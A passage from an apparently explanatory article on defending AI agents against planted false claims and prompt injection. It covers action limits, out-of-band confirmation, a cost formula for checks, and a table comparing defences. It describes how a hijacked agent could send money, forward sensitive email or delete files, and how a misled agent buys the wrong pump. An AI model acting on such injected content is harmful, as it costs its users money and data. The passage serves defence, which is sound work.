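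*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy, suggests why models may struggle with that decision. Developers usually pretrain models on text without recording where each document came from, so a model has to learn to tell sources apart mainly by style, which an attacker can copy. Researchers have trained small models on documents with web addresses attached, and larger models trained this way might judge sources better.

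### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Since no check catches every false claim, developers can also limit the damage an agent can do after believing one. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds whether or not the worker believes the customer. For agents, the most important limits are on actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection*, about its browser agent, lists examples of what a hijacked agent could do, including sending money, forwarding a sensitive email and deleting files.

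One of OpenAI's controls detects when a link would send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either blocks the link or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This protects secrets, but it wouldn't stop the brewery's agent from buying the wrong pump, because buying a pump is what the owner asked for.

Asking the owner to approve the purchase may not help much either. If the request says "K40 pump, £1,800, no service for five years", the owner sees the same false promise that misled the agent. A useful confirmation has to bring in information from somewhere else. What that involves depends on the action:

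- Before a payment, the agent or the owner can confirm the supplier's account details through a phone number they already had, rather than one from the email that announced the change.
- Before an installation, the agent can require the software package to be on a list that a person has approved, instead of only checking that it exists.
- Before saving a lasting memory, the agent can record who made the claim and ask the user to confirm anything that would redirect money or make a source trusted.

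Every confirmation costs time. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that somebody has misled the agent, d the chance that the check reveals it, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of the check. Suppose p is 0.5%, d is 80% and the brewery would lose the full £1,800. The check is then worth up to £7.20, which pays for about 14 minutes of the owner's time at £30 an hour. For a £20 part it is worth only 8p, so the agent should just order it. A false memory deserves more care than a single purchase of the same value, because it can affect many later orders.

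An agent that asks about everything would also make its confirmations less effective, since people who approve dozens of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI advises users to check confirmation requests carefully, give agents narrow instructions and keep them logged out of accounts where possible. Checking requests relies on the user's attention, and narrow instructions and logged-out accounts limit what the agent can do. OpenAI doesn't report how often its confirmations interrupt people or how often people approve a harmful action.

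Waiting a day before paying a new charity would give others time to expose a fake one, but it would also delay donations to real charities when the money is most urgently needed. Limits on an agent's actions also don't protect a user who reads a false report and acts on it without the agent's help.

### The defences compared

The table includes balanced training, described in the previous section, because it is one of the few defences that change how the model itself weighs new claims against its priors.

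| Defence | What it covers | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the search index | Retrieval bias: evidence that search can't reach | *With Argus Eyes* presents a method for finding and repairing such gaps | Needs control of the index, which an agent's user rarely has |
| Blocking user-generated pages | Retrieval: closes one route for planted text, but adds a bias against first-hand reports | In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the score for report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 | Two fewer citations per report, and the loss of useful experience |
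| Fact-checks and source warnings | Source authority, and mistaken priors when the check finds good evidence | With correct, ready-made checks, Schlichtkrull's models passed on 5% of attacks instead of 88% | More searches and model calls, and an unknown number of rejected honest pages |
| Separate answers or majority filters | Source authority: limits the influence of a few planted pages | Planted answers fell from 43% to 6% in tests by Quan and colleagues | Six points of accuracy without an attack, and twice the time |
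| Signatures and source labels | Source authority: forged identities and hidden copies | Labels added 0.6 points of accuracy in the Astute RAG experiment | Publishers have to sign their pages, and true origin doesn't make a claim true |
| Balanced training | Model priors: when to keep an answer and when to change it | Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation 23% of the time instead of 61% | Extra training, with less benefit likely on unfamiliar subjects |
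| Independent confirmation and limits on actions | Harm from all three weaknesses, if the agent has to act to cause it | OpenAI uses such controls but gives no success rates | Delay and human attention |
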